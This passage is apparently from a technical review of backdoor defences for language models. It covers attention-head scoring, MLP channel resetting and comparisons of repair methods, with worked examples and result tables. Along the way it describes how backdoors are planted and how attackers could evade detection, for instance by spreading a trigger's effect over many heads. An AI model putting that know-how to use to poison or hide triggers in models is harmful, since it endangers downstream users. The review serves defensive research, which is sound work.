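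Pruning mattered more against LWP, an attack that plants the backdoor in every layer. LWP worked on 83.55% of triggered inputs when the defense used only the penalty, and on 14.57% when it also used pruning. When the attacker also knew the user's training data, LWP still worked on 71% of triggered inputs after PURE.

PURE is weaker against HiddenKiller, whose trigger is a sentence structure, so there is no single token for attention to concentrate on. Jin and colleagues explain that the attention weights stay dispersed and the heads do not stand out. In their tests on BERT, the attack success rate (ASR) after PURE was 17% for BadNets and 35% for HiddenKiller in sentiment classification, and 18% and 34% in sorting news by topic.

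Zhao, Xu and Yuan also measured an ASR of about 35% for HiddenKiller after PURE, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning. They point out that even a clean model misclassifies a fair number of HiddenKiller's rewritten sentences, because putting a review into a rare form can make its meaning less clear. That probably explains part of the ASR for sentiment, but it is less likely to explain the ASR for news topics, since paraphrasing a football report doesn't change its topic.

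### Attention collapse inside a prompt

Large language models add a complication. Their heads often put heavy weight on the first token or on punctuation even when there is no backdoor, a pattern known as an attention sink. A defender who treated every concentrated head as suspicious would raise many false alarms. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing the Trigger*, therefore leave out special markers and punctuation before they measure concentration. They take the weights that one token gives to the remaining content words, rescale them to add up to 1, and compute

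collapse = log m + Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where m is the number of content tokens and pⱼ is the rescaled weight on token j. The score is zero when the content tokens share the attention equally and log m when one of them takes all of it.

Suppose the first token of a prompt is a sink with a weight of 0.6, and four content words share the remaining 0.4 equally. The rescaled weights are 0.25 each, and the collapse score is 0. If one of the four words is instead a trigger with a weight of 0.37, and the other three have 0.01 each, the rescaled weights are 0.925 for the trigger and 0.025 for each of the others. The score rises to about 1.04, out of a possible 1.39, although the sink's weight is still 0.6.

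Fan and colleagues average only the highest scores in each attention head, because only a few tokens may react to the trigger and an average over all of them would hide the effect. They then compare the result with that of the other heads in the layer. In a backdoored Qwen2.5 model, a trigger word dominated the attention of a few heads, while attention to it remained diffuse in a benign model. Their defence flattens the suspicious attention weights while the model reads the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. They acknowledge that MLP layers and other paths may also contribute to a backdoor, and that an attacker could make each head less conspicuous by spreading the trigger's effect over many heads.

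Something similar happens in models that process images as well as text. *PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a small black square in the centre of the picture as the trigger. In the early layers, attention looked much the same with and without the square. In the deeper layers, attention shifted from the objects in the picture to the square, which fits the finding that BERT's drifting heads are concentrated in its last layers.

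### Scoring heads by similarity and importance

Jin and colleagues check whether different heads attend to the same tokens, whereas PURE checks whether a single head concentrates its attention. In ordinary text, different heads attend to different things, but Jin and colleagues argue that a trigger is such an easy cue that many heads attend to the same tokens. In principle, their approach also works for triggers that consist of a sentence form, because two heads that spread their attention over the same subordinate clause have very similar attention patterns, even though neither concentrates on a single word.

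The trigger is in the prompt and the bad behaviour is in the answer, so Jin and colleagues use the part of the attention map that connects the two. If the prompt has P tokens and the model generates G tokens, this part is a table with G rows and P columns. They write the rows one after another as a single long vector and compare two heads, with vectors u and v, by their cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

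Suppose a model answers the prompt "the film bores" with one token. One head gives the three words weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is 0.26. The attacker then puts "cf" in front of the prompt, and both heads give it a weight of 0.9. If the first head gives the other words 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02 and the second gives them 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, the similarity rises to 0.998.

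Jin and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama-2 and compared its attention heads on clean and triggered inputs. The table gives the 99th percentile of similarity, which only 1% of head pairs exceed.

| Input to the backdoored model | BadNets | HiddenKiller | Composite attack (CBA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9149 | 0.8854 | 0.9298 |
| Triggered | 0.9921 | 0.9717 | 0.9954 |

Similarity alone would also flag harmless heads that happen to work alike, so the score takes in how much each head affects the result. If O is the output of head h and L is the model's loss, the head's importance is

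importance(h) = average of | O · ∂L/∂O |

This is an estimate of how much the loss would change if the head's output disappeared. Dividing it by the largest importance of any head puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The safety score of a head is then

S = 1 − [α × highest similarity + (1 − α) × normalised importance]

where "highest similarity" is the similarity to whichever other head is most like it. Jin and colleagues set α to 0.7, so similarity counts for more than importance. They also set a threshold τ of 0.3. A head with S below 0.3 is suspicious, one with S above 0.7 is safe, and the rest are intermediate. Three invented heads show how this works:

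| Head | Highest similarity | Normalised importance | S | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1 − (0.693 + 0.180) = 0.127 | suspicious |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 − (0.210 + 0.030) = 0.760 | safe |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1 − (0.490 + 0.120) = 0.390 | intermediate |

The defence goes on to pull heads like A towards the average attention map of heads like B.

### How reliable the head score is

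The evidence for the score has a large gap because Jin and colleagues do not report results for a clean model given triggered inputs. They write that similarity is higher in backdoored models than in clean ones, but both rows of their table come from backdoored models, one with clean inputs and the other with triggered inputs. Inserting several odd phrases or forcing a sentence into a rare form could make the heads of any model more alike, so without the missing comparison the false alarm rate for clean models is unknown. Lyu and colleagues did report how often clean models show drift. A cut-off of 0.95 would separate the table's six figures by input type, but each figure summarises many comparisons, so the table doesn't show how much single prompts vary.

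The method starts to work only when a triggered input arrives, so it leaves in place any backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared. It also leaves in place any backdoor whose trigger does not cause unusual similarity. Importance poses a practical problem too, because the loss compares the model's answer with a correct one, and an incoming prompt does not include a correct answer. Jin and colleagues nevertheless describe the deployed method as needing no labels.

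With α at 0.7, a head whose highest similarity is 0.3 counts as "safe" only if its normalised importance is below 0.3. At a similarity of 0.4, the limit on importance drops to about 0.07. Safe heads are therefore mostly heads that have little effect on the loss. Choosing such heads makes some sense if the defender measures importance on triggered text, where the heads behind the attacker's answer should matter most. But a head that matters little is not necessarily clean, and its attention may be a poor example for a more important head to match.

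Useful heads can also fall on the wrong side of the threshold. On clean text, 1% of pairs in the BadNets model already had a similarity above 0.9149. A head with that similarity falls below 0.3 if its normalised importance exceeds 0.2.

How often this happens depends on whether a head is compared with the others in its layer, as in the formula, or with every other head in the model, as the text describes. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads. If the closest one per cent of pairs were spread evenly, about a quarter of the heads would have such a close partner among the 31 others in their layer. Nearly every head would have one among the 1,023 others in the whole model, even on clean text, so the similarity term would hardly separate one head from another. Comparing within a layer therefore seems more workable. The formula also uses the full attention map, not just the part from answer to prompt.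 This is unavoidable for BERT, which does not generate an answer.

Jin and colleagues found the lowest attack success rate (ASR) with α between 0.6 and 0.8. For four of five attacks, raising τ above 0.3 brought little further improvement. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure ASR, and so cannot use it to tune α and τ. However, Jin and colleagues did use the same values in all their main experiments.

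The similarity finding may also not hold for long answers. It was checked on sentiment and news classification, where Llama-2 only has to produce a label such as "World". Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, argue that attention is a much less reliable sign of a backdoor in free text, because it adapts at every step to the tokens the model has just written. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that their defence works less well on sentiment steering than on targeted refusal because a hostile tone spreads through the whole answer without causing concentrated abnormalities in attention.

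### Evidence that MLP layers store the backdoor

Li and Kim also question whether attention heads are the right place to look for the backdoor. They poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat and recorded how much each weight changed. This let them undo the changes in one kind of component while keeping them in another.

| Changes undone | Result |
|---|---|
| All attention changes | Backdoor still works |
| All MLP changes | Backdoor gone |
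| MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers | Backdoor still works |
| MLP changes in 12 or more consecutive layers | Backdoor gone |
| MLP changes in 4 to 6 layers, with the attention changes | Backdoor gone |

The backdoor survived even when Li and Kim shuffled the MLP changes between layers. They conclude that the MLP layers hold many overlapping copies of the link between trigger and behaviour, and that attention mainly amplifies the trigger's signal.

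The first two rows are strong evidence that the backdoor in this model needed the changes to the MLP layers but not the changes to attention. The last row shows that the attention changes still helped, since the backdoor was much easier to remove without them. Li and Kim give verdicts rather than attack success rates, so a backdoor that "still works" may have become weaker. Their results also don't support their claim that activation in any single layer can set off the behaviour, because undoing the changes in 12 of the 32 layers removes the backdoor even though the other 20 still have poisoned MLP weights.

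Earlier work on much smaller models supports this. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, studied toy models whose output turned negative after a trigger. Only MLP layers pushed the output strongly towards negative words, and the first layer had the largest effect. The attention heads either pushed it towards positive words or didn't push it in either direction. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLP layers during poisoning, the models still learned a backdoor, but training took 50% longer and the effect was 60% weaker. So attention can learn to carry a weak backdoor when nothing else can change.

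The two studies differ on how widely the backdoor spreads. Lamparth and Reuel found the early MLP layers and the representations of the trigger words most important, whereas Li and Kim found that clearing the early layers was not enough to remove the backdoor, even when the poisoning had left the trigger's representation unchanged. Differences in the models' size and in how they acquired the backdoor could both explain this. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the Microsoft paper on dormant neurons, shows that an attacker can also choose to confine a backdoor to a few neurons in an MLP layer.

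### Finding MLP channels with synthetic backdoors

Inspecting layers one by one will not isolate a backdoor whose copies are spread over many layers. Li and Kim instead ask which MLP weights change whenever a model learns a backdoor. In their method, BD-VAX, which is inspired by vaccination, the defender plants several harmless backdoors in copies of the suspect model and looks for the changes they have in common.

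For each synthetic backdoor, the defender takes 500 ordinary instructions with answers and makes poisoned copies of them. The copies pair an invented trigger with an invented behaviour, such as "PurpleWolf" with the answer "You are garbage!". The defender then fine-tunes the suspect model twice, once on the clean and poisoned examples together and once on the clean examples alone. The difference between the two resulting sets of weights is

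Δ = weights after poisoned training − weights after clean training

Both versions start from the suspect model, so any backdoor it already had is in both and largely cancels out when the defender compares them. The effects of ordinary fine-tuning cancel in the same way. The remaining difference comes mostly from learning the new backdoor, and the defender can find it without the real trigger or a clean reference model. By default, BD-VAX repeats this with six synthetic backdoors.

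It then scores the channels of each MLP layer. A channel is one neuron together with the weights through which it reads the hidden state and writes back to it. If Δᵢⱼ is the change to channel j caused by synthetic backdoor i, the score is

sⱼ = average size of Δᵢⱼ + λ × average agreement between the Δᵢⱼ

The size is the length of Δᵢⱼ as a vector. The agreement is the cosine similarity between the changes from two synthetic backdoors, with negative values counted as zero, and λ is 0.01. Suppose two synthetic backdoors change one channel by (0.03, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.03). The average size is 0.05 and the agreement is 0.96, so the score is 0.0596. If the second change were (−0.04, 0.03), the agreement would be 0 and the score 0.05. A channel that both backdoors change by (0.003, 0.004) has an agreement of 1 but a score of only 0.015, because the changes are small.

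For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the defender selects the top 3% of MLP channels and resets their weights to random values using the model's original initialization method. If the backdoor came in a LoRA adapter and the defender can change only the adapter, BD-VAX instead zeroes the rows or columns of the low-rank matrices that correspond to the selected channels, and it needs to select 35% of the channels. Fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples then retrains the reset channels for ordinary tasks.

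The scores help find the channels that carry the backdoor. In the adapter setting, BD-VAX reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets refusal backdoor to 10.66%, while a baseline that picked channels at random and then fine-tuned left it at about 91%. But agreement between the synthetic backdoors, the idea behind the comparison with vaccines, contributed little. Ranking channels by size alone gave an ASR of 10.26%, and ranking them by agreement alone gave 77.04%. Combining agreement with size preserved slightly more ordinary performance, with an average of 59.42% on ten benchmarks against 58.86% for size alone. Using several synthetic backdoors still helped, since the ASR was 40.91% with only one.

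The method works without the real trigger, but the defender has to guess what kind of behaviour that trigger causes and plant backdoors that produce it. Li and Kim took the channels they had found with sentiment-steering backdoors and reset them in models with other backdoors. This worked well against other triggers for the same behaviour, reducing the composite attack's ASR, for example, from 60% to 5%. Against a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, the ASR fell only from 98.84% to 84.26%, whereas it fell to 7.54% when the synthetic backdoors also produced refusals. The channels the method finds therefore seem to belong to one type of behaviour rather than to a general mechanism for backdoors.

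### Whether attention stores the backdoor or carries it

Some experiments give attention a larger role than Li and Kim's first results suggest. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made single attention heads in the most sensitive layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct spread their attention evenly over all tokens. This reduced the ASR by between 38.2% and 60.2%, depending on the trigger.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments remove different things. Li and Kim undid the changes that poisoning had made to the attention weights, which left the heads able to pass on information about the trigger, as they do for any other word. Flattening a head's attention stops it from selecting any tokens, even those it selected before the attack. The first experiment therefore tests whether poisoning had to change attention, and the second tests whether the backdoor needs attention to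 run. Both results would occur if the link between trigger and behaviour were stored in the MLP layers and the trigger signal reached them through a few heads. This arrangement would also produce the drifting and unusually similar heads that other researchers found. A defence that changes only those heads might then block the signal but leave the stored link intact.

The relative importance of MLP channels and attention heads differs between models, and Li and Kim's own results do not support ignoring attention in every model. When they applied BD-VAX to an adapter for Mistral-7B-Instruct, suppressing MLP channels alone left the ASR high, so they also had to suppress attention heads, which they scored in a similar way. The ASR was 100% before the defence. With 40% of the MLP channels suppressed, it fell to 53.27% when they also suppressed two heads, 23.23% with four and 8.12% with eight.

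Attention heads that carry a trigger's signal may also serve ordinary functions. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, in which a three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German. The researchers gave the models a fake Latin phrase and replaced one head's output with its average output for the real phrase. If this made a French or German continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They used the same technique, activation patching, to find the heads that normally carry information about which language to write in.

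About three to six of the ten strongest heads of each kind were the same, depending on the model and the language, which is far more than chance would produce. The trigger appeared to reuse heads that the models already had for choosing a language. The models detected the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers, before the signal reached these heads.

Lasnier and colleagues warn that a detector looking for abnormal activations may miss a backdoor that works through normal ones, and that removing the heads it uses could damage ordinary abilities. In the eight-billion-parameter model, removing the shared heads made the model worse at predicting German text both after the trigger and after an ordinary German passage. Removing the shared heads for French had no significant effect in either of the two larger models, perhaps because their training data contained so much French that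 they default to it. These models could already switch languages, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing heads.

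## Pulling suspicious heads towards clean ones and repairing the damage

Jin and colleagues sort a model's attention heads into safe, intermediate and suspicious ones. They then train the suspicious heads to distribute their attention as the safe heads do, which removes most of the backdoor but makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. To recover the lost performance, they fine-tune the model on clean examples while barely changing the suspicious heads.

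### The alignment step

For an input x, the reference is the average attention map of the safe heads:

Ā(x) = (1 / number of safe heads) × Σ A_h(x), summed over the safe heads h

The alignment loss adds up how far each suspicious head is from this average:

L(x) = Σ ‖ A_h(x) − Ā(x) ‖², summed over the suspicious heads h

The squared distance between two maps is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The safe heads' weights stay frozen during this step, because otherwise training could also reduce the loss by moving the safe heads towards the suspicious ones.

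Suppose BERT reads two tokens, the trigger "cf" and the word "dull". Each head then has a two-by-two attention map, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives attention. The table shows each map on a single line.

| | "cf" to "cf" | "cf" to "dull" | "dull" to "cf" | "dull" to "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe head 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Safe head 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
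| Average of the safe heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Suspicious head | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Suspicious head after one step | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The suspicious head differs from the average by 0.4 in the first two entries and by 0.6 in the last two, so the loss is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.04. A step that moves every weight halfway to the average lowers the loss to 0.26.

Real training can't set attention weights directly. It changes the weights that produce the queries and keys, and these determine the attention through the exponential formula. With two tokens, if a row puts weight a on the trigger and the reference puts r there, the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's score is

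4 (a − r) × a (1 − a)

For the bottom row of the example, with a = 0.9 and r = 0.3, this is 0.216. If the head had put 0.99 on the trigger, the value would be only 0.027, even though the head would be further from the reference. The heads that a trigger controls most completely therefore get the weakest signal to change. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight, partly offsets this.

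Alignment is also limited by its reference. In the example, "dull" still gives the trigger a weight of 0.3 when the repair is complete, because it does so in the safe heads too, so the trigger's influence through this head shrinks but does not vanish. The loss also acts only on a head's attention pattern. It gives no direct signal to the weights that determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to, or to the same layer's MLP, and other experiments suggest that MLP layers store the backdoor.

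### Fine-tuning each head at its own rate

The second step is ordinary training on clean examples, except that the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves a weight, depends on the head's class.

| Class of head | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Safe | 0.0002 |
| Intermediate | 0.0001 |
| Suspicious | 0.000005 |

Jin and colleagues set the learning rate for safe heads at 40 times the rate for suspicious ones because they worry that fine-tuning all heads at the same rate would update the weights behind the backdoor and reactivate it. The model therefore recovers its performance on the task mainly through changes to the safe heads. Training lasts three passes over the data. If the result is not good enough, the defender scores the heads again and repeats both steps.

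In tests, the attack success rate (ASR) fell and clean accuracy rose slightly as the rate for suspicious heads went down and the rate for safe heads went up. The main text gives 0.0002 and 0.000005 as the best pair for both ASR and clean accuracy, but the appendix reports the lowest ASR at 0.0003 and 0.00001. The discrepancy matters little for the method because both pairs keep a large gap between the rates for the two classes of heads.

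### What each step contributes

Jin and colleagues also ran each step without the other. For classification they used BadNets, HiddenKiller, CbaT, NWS and BGMAttack. CbaT uses exclamatory sentences as triggers and keeps the poisoned examples' correct labels, NWS replaces words with chosen synonyms, and BGMAttack has ChatGPT rewrite the whole text. For written answers they used VPI, Sleeper and the composite attack CBA. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, averaged over the attacks in that task.

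| Model and task | No defence | Alignment only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 90.3 / 94.2 | 83.2 / 20.9 | 90.6 / 60.5 | 89.7 / 16.9 |
| BERT, news topics | 89.9 / 95.7 | 81.7 / 18.6 | 89.5 / 42.1 | 89.2 / 15.2 |
| Llama-2 7B, sentiment | 84.2 / 86.2 | 80.0 / 25.5 | 83.6 / 61.2 | 83.3 / 22.1 |
| Llama-2 7B, news topics | 80.9 / 79.6 | 78.1 / 30.8 | 81.2 / 45.0 | 80.9 / 25.9 |
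| Llama-2 7B, sentiment steering | 89.2 / 90.0 | 80.4 / 26.6 | 88.7 / 63.2 | 87.9 / 21.6 |
| Llama-2 7B, targeted refusal | 91.8 / 94.5 | 83.8 / 20.4 | 89.9 / 54.2 | 88.9 / 13.7 |
| Mistral 7B, sentiment steering | 95.8 / 91.3 | 85.1 / 26.1 | 91.7 / 40.1 | 91.8 / 21.4 |
| Mistral 7B, targeted refusal | 96.7 / 98.0 | 86.0 / 16.5 | 93.1 / 46.0 | 93.3 / 11.7 |

Most of the backdoor removal comes from alignment. Alone, it lowers the mean ASR to between 16% and 31%, but it also lowers accuracy by 2.8 to 10.7 points. Fine-tuning alone lowers accuracy much less but leaves the ASR between 40% and 63%. Combining the two gives nearly the accuracy of fine-tuning alone and a lower ASR than alignment alone.

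With Mistral, the full method still loses 3.4 to 4.1 points of accuracy. Fine-tuning alone loses about as much, so the loss probably comes from the clean training and not from damage left by the alignment.

Fine-tuning did not bring the backdoor back in these tests. Adding it to alignment lowered the ASR in 29 of the 32 combinations of model, task and attack, and raised it by at most 2.2 points in the other three. Some of this improvement may be unrelated to the backdoor. After alignment alone, the BERT sentiment classifier mislabels 16.8% of clean reviews, and a model that makes so many mistakes will also put some triggered reviews in the attacker's class by accident. Fine-tuning cuts its errors on clean reviews by 6.5 points and the ASR by 4.0, so fixing ordinary mistakes could explain the whole drop in ASR.

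Alignment also works against HiddenKiller, whose trigger has no single word to attract attention. On BERT, alignment alone left an ASR of 15.0% for sentiment and 10.4% for news topics, compared with about 35% and 34% for PURE. This is good evidence for comparing heads with each other, as Jin and colleagues do, rather than only measuring how concentrated each head's attention is.

The column for fine-tuning alone is not a fair measure of what clean fine-tuning can do. Jin and colleagues kept the separate learning rates in that test, so the suspicious heads, where they expect the backdoor to be, hardly changed. That setting makes sense after alignment has corrected those heads, but without alignment it largely preserves the weights the defender wants to overwrite. The learning rate can matter a great deal. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Loss, the Silver Bullet Targeting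 Backdoor Attacks*, fine-tuned a poisoned BERT on clean film reviews and found that BadNets still worked on 94.5% of triggered inputs at a learning rate of 0.00002, but on 56.8% at 0.00005. The ablation therefore shows that alignment adds a lot to fine-tuning with these separate learning rates, but it probably overstates the advantage over well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why alignment damages ordinary performance

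Jin and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the task information that suspicious heads also carry. A head that attends to "cf" when it is present may otherwise attend to words the model needs for judging sentiment, such as "dull" or "brilliant". Pulling that head towards a different pattern then weakens both the backdoor and the sentiment classifier.

Using a single average as the target adds to the damage. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens and the model has ten safe heads, each of which puts 0.91 of its attention on a different token and 0.01 on each of the others. Their average gives every token a weight of 0.1, so the suspicious heads are all trained to spread their attention evenly, which none of the safe heads does. Real heads are less regular, but averaging many different maps generally gives a flatter map than most of them. The formula also uses one average for the whole model,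 so a head in an early layer that connects neighbouring words gets the same target as a head in a late layer that gathers information for the final prediction.

The safe heads may therefore not be needed as a reference. If their average is nearly flat, alignment works mostly by spreading attention out. PURE's penalty on concentrated attention does this without a reference, and on its own it was almost as effective against BadNets as the full PURE method. Jin and colleagues did not include the obvious control, which is to align the suspicious heads with a perfectly even map and compare the ASR and accuracy. Their results therefore show that moving the suspicious heads helps, but not that the safe heads are a good target.

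Later work suggests that a more precise intervention may do less damage to ordinary performance. *SafeSeek* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the circuit, or set of connected components, behind a refusal backdoor. Removing a circuit with a sparsity of 0.42% sharply reduced the ASR, with a negligible effect on ordinary abilities. The researchers concluded that poisoning had created specialised components that the model does not use for reasoning or knowledge.

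The two findings are compatible. *SafeSeek* removes only components that belong to the backdoor circuit and not to the clean one, so it spares shared components by design. Jin and colleagues change whole heads and score heads as more suspicious the more they matter to the model's output, so their method is likely to alter heads used for both the backdoor and ordinary behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues' language-switching backdoor reused some of the model's ordinary heads, so the backdoor and clean circuits may not be fully separable in every model.

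### Making suspicious heads more alike

The method flags heads partly because their attention maps are too similar, but then, oddly, trains all the flagged heads to match the same map. If the alignment succeeds, these heads will be more alike than they were before.

This is not a contradiction as far as the attack is concerned, because the harm comes from the heads' shared attention to the trigger, and their similar maps are a symptom. Ten heads that all fix on "cf" pass on a strong signal, while ten that spread their attention evenly pass on little about any one word.

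It is a problem for the safety score S, though. A head is suspicious if S is below 0.3, and two perfectly aligned heads have a similarity of 1, which gives

S = 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 × importance = 0.3 × (1 − importance)

This is below 0.3 for any head whose importance is above zero, so a second round of scoring would flag every fully aligned head again, even if the backdoor were gone. In practice the alignment is incomplete and similarity stays below 1, but many aligned heads could still fall under the threshold. The low learning rate in the second step keeps the aligned heads close together.

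A defender therefore can't use the score to decide when to stop. Jin and colleagues instead assess the model's performance after each round and continue if they think it could improve. A defender can easily check clean accuracy but needs the trigger to check the ASR. Monitoring is also harder after the repair, because the repaired model's heads might be similar enough to start the defence on harmless inputs. The defender would need a new similarity baseline after each repair.

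*DetectViT* (2026), a method for vision transformers, also uses the similarity between heads, but to detect suspicious images while the model is running. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of heads in a layer, takes the mean, and scores an image by the highest mean of any layer. A high score indicates that all the heads in a layer attend to the same region, as they do when a trigger patch dominates their attention. Because *DetectViT* leaves the weights alone, it avoids the problem that repair makes heads more alike. Taking the mean also makes it less prone to chance matches than Jin and colleagues' method, which uses only the single closest partner.

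### Results against other repairs of classifiers

For classification, Jin and colleagues compared their method with pruning, PURE and MEFT. They stopped pruning once accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. MEFT, the method of Liu and colleagues, first trains the model on clean text to give the labels probabilities that are as equal as possible. This pulls the representations of the classes together, so triggered inputs are no longer especially close to the target class. This training stops when the centres of two classes almost coincide, and ordinary fine-tuning then separates the classes again. None of these methods needs the trigger, the poisoned data or a clean model.

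The table again gives mean clean accuracy and mean ASR over the five attacks.

| Model and task | Pruning | MEFT | PURE | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 88.9 / 32.9 | 89.1 / 26.4 | 87.7 / 26.0 | 89.7 / 16.9 |
| BERT, news topics | 88.5 / 26.7 | 89.5 / 15.7 | 88.8 / 25.2 | 89.2 / 15.2 |
| Llama-2 7B, sentiment | 81.7 / 43.2 | 81.9 / 25.0 | 81.2 / 35.4 | 83.3 / 22.1 |
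| Llama-2 7B, news topics | 76.6 / 46.8 | 79.4 / 25.8 | 78.4 / 41.5 | 80.9 / 25.9 |

Head alignment clearly beats pruning and PURE in both accuracy and ASR. Its lead over MEFT is large only for sentiment classification with BERT. On news topics the two methods have almost the same ASR, and MEFT had the lower ASR in five of the twenty tests. The largest of these gaps were on Llama-2, where MEFT's ASR was 20.0% with CbaT and 26.0% with HiddenKiller, compared with 23.5% and 30.5% for head alignment. MEFT also doesn't need to score or change individual heads, or wait for a triggered input.

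Jin and colleagues seem to have tested these baselines fairly. For BERT on film reviews, they measured an ASR of 15% for BadNets and 38% for HiddenKiller after MEFT, while Liu and colleagues reported 19% and 37%. Their results for PURE are also close to those of its developers.

### Results on written answers

For sentiment steering and targeted refusal, the three competing methods work very differently, and two of them can't repair a model that is already trained.

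*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents GraCeFul, a method that cleans the training set before training begins. It computes the gradient that each example would produce, extracts the low-frequency part with a cosine transform, and sorts the examples into two clusters. It then discards the smaller cluster, on the assumption that the attacker poisoned only a minority of the data.

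Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present MuScleLoRA, which also acts during training on the poisoned set, in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They found that models learn the simple link between trigger and target faster than the ordinary task. MuScleLoRA uses a specially scaled LoRA adapter to limit what the model can learn, and steers each update towards the direction that a few dozen clean examples would give.

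*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the backdoor in the weights and intervenes while the model generates text. A second model computes its own probability for each token the suspect model proposes. If the suspect model's probability is at least 20 times as high, CleanGen discards the token and replaces it with one from the second model. The second model may also have a backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it.

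| Model and task | CleanGen | MuScleLoRA | GraCeFul | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, sentiment steering | 85.6 / 31.3 | 79.4 / 20.2 | 86.7 / 14.9 | 87.9 / 21.6 |
| Llama-2 7B, targeted refusal | 87.5 / 26.2 | 82.0 / 18.4 | 87.8 / 20.9 | 88.9 / 13.7 |
| Mistral 7B, sentiment steering | 91.3 / 27.3 | 84.7 / 16.6 | 92.2 / 13.9 | 91.8 / 21.4 |
| Mistral 7B, targeted refusal | 91.4 / 23.2 | 82.2 / 15.0 | 91.3 / 16.4 | 93.3 / 11.7 |

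Head alignment had the lowest ASR in all six tests of targeted refusal but in only one of six tests of sentiment steering. It did most clearly worse than GraCeFul on Mistral with the VPI attack, where its ASR was 20.32% compared with GraCeFul's 9.03%. GraCeFul's accuracy was also slightly higher, at 90.54% compared with 90.15%. This comparison matters little in practice to someone who has downloaded a finished model, because GraCeFul needs the poisoned dataset and control over training. Someone who has the dataset would have good reason to filter it first.

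This half of the comparison is less reliable than the classification half, because the competing defenses did much worse here than in other researchers' tests. Wu, Cheng and colleagues tested GraCeFul on Llama-2 with four question-answering datasets and three attacks and measured an ASR of 0% in all twelve cases, while Jin and colleagues measured between 9% and 21%. CleanGen's developers reported an ASR of 2% for VPI sentiment steering, while Jin and colleagues measured 34% on Llama-2 and 30% on Mistral.

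Differences in the attacks and in how success was counted may explain part of this. Wu, Cheng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer matched the attacker's text exactly, which gives the lowest possible ASR. CleanGen's results may also depend on the reference model. Its developers fine-tuned theirs on 2,000 chat examples, whereas Jin and colleagues used the target model as it was before fine-tuning. Refusals are also hard for CleanGen in principle. If the poisoned model gives a refusal's first word a probability of 0.95 and the reference model gives it 0.05, the ratio is 19, and CleanGen keeps the word.

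MuScleLoRA's loss of accuracy, by contrast, has independent support. Accuracy fell by 9 to 15 points on average in these tests, and Wu, Cheng and colleagues found that it fell from 63% to 40% on one question-answering set. They also found that accuracy fell to 29% with CleanGen on the same set, although CleanGen's developers had measured almost no change in answer quality. Exact matching marks an answer wrong if its wording differs from the expected answer, so the choice of accuracy measure can affect which defence appears to reduce accuracy most. Jin and colleagues define clean accuracy as classification accuracy, which does not specify when a written answer counts as correct.

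### How far the results reach

Jin and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training examples, or 6,400 of the 32,000 instructions in their writing tasks. Real attackers may use far fewer. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in an agent by poisoning 0.1% of its pretraining data. A heavily trained backdoor may make attention heads unusually similar, and a weaker one that still works might produce too little similarity for the method to detect.

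The method was tested on BERT, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, which were already old when it appeared. The Llama-2 classifiers were weak even before any defence was applied. They labelled 84.2% of clean reviews correctly, compared with 90.3% for the much smaller BERT, which suggests that Llama-2 could have done better with better fine-tuning. The published results are averages of five runs and don't show how much the runs varied, so differences of one or two points between methods mean little.

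After the full defence, the ASR in individual tests ranged from 8.5% to 30.5%. Some of this is not due to the backdoor. Zhao, Xu and Yuan fine-tuned a BERT model that had never been poisoned and found that it misclassified 8.3% of negative reviews with a rare word inserted, and 25.5% of those rewritten in HiddenKiller's sentence form. HiddenKiller's ASR after head alignment was 15.7%, which is lower than that 25.5%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one attack aims to turn negative reviews positive and the other does the reverse. Still, a result of 15% could mean that the backdoor was removed completely or only partly. Testing an unpoisoned model on the same triggered inputs would have shown which was true for each attack.

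Ordinary mistakes are less likely to explain the ASR for written answers, because a clean model rarely refuses a harmless request or turns hostile. An ASR of about 20% on written answers is a serious risk. If each triggered prompt has an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker who sends ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

### A test on newer models

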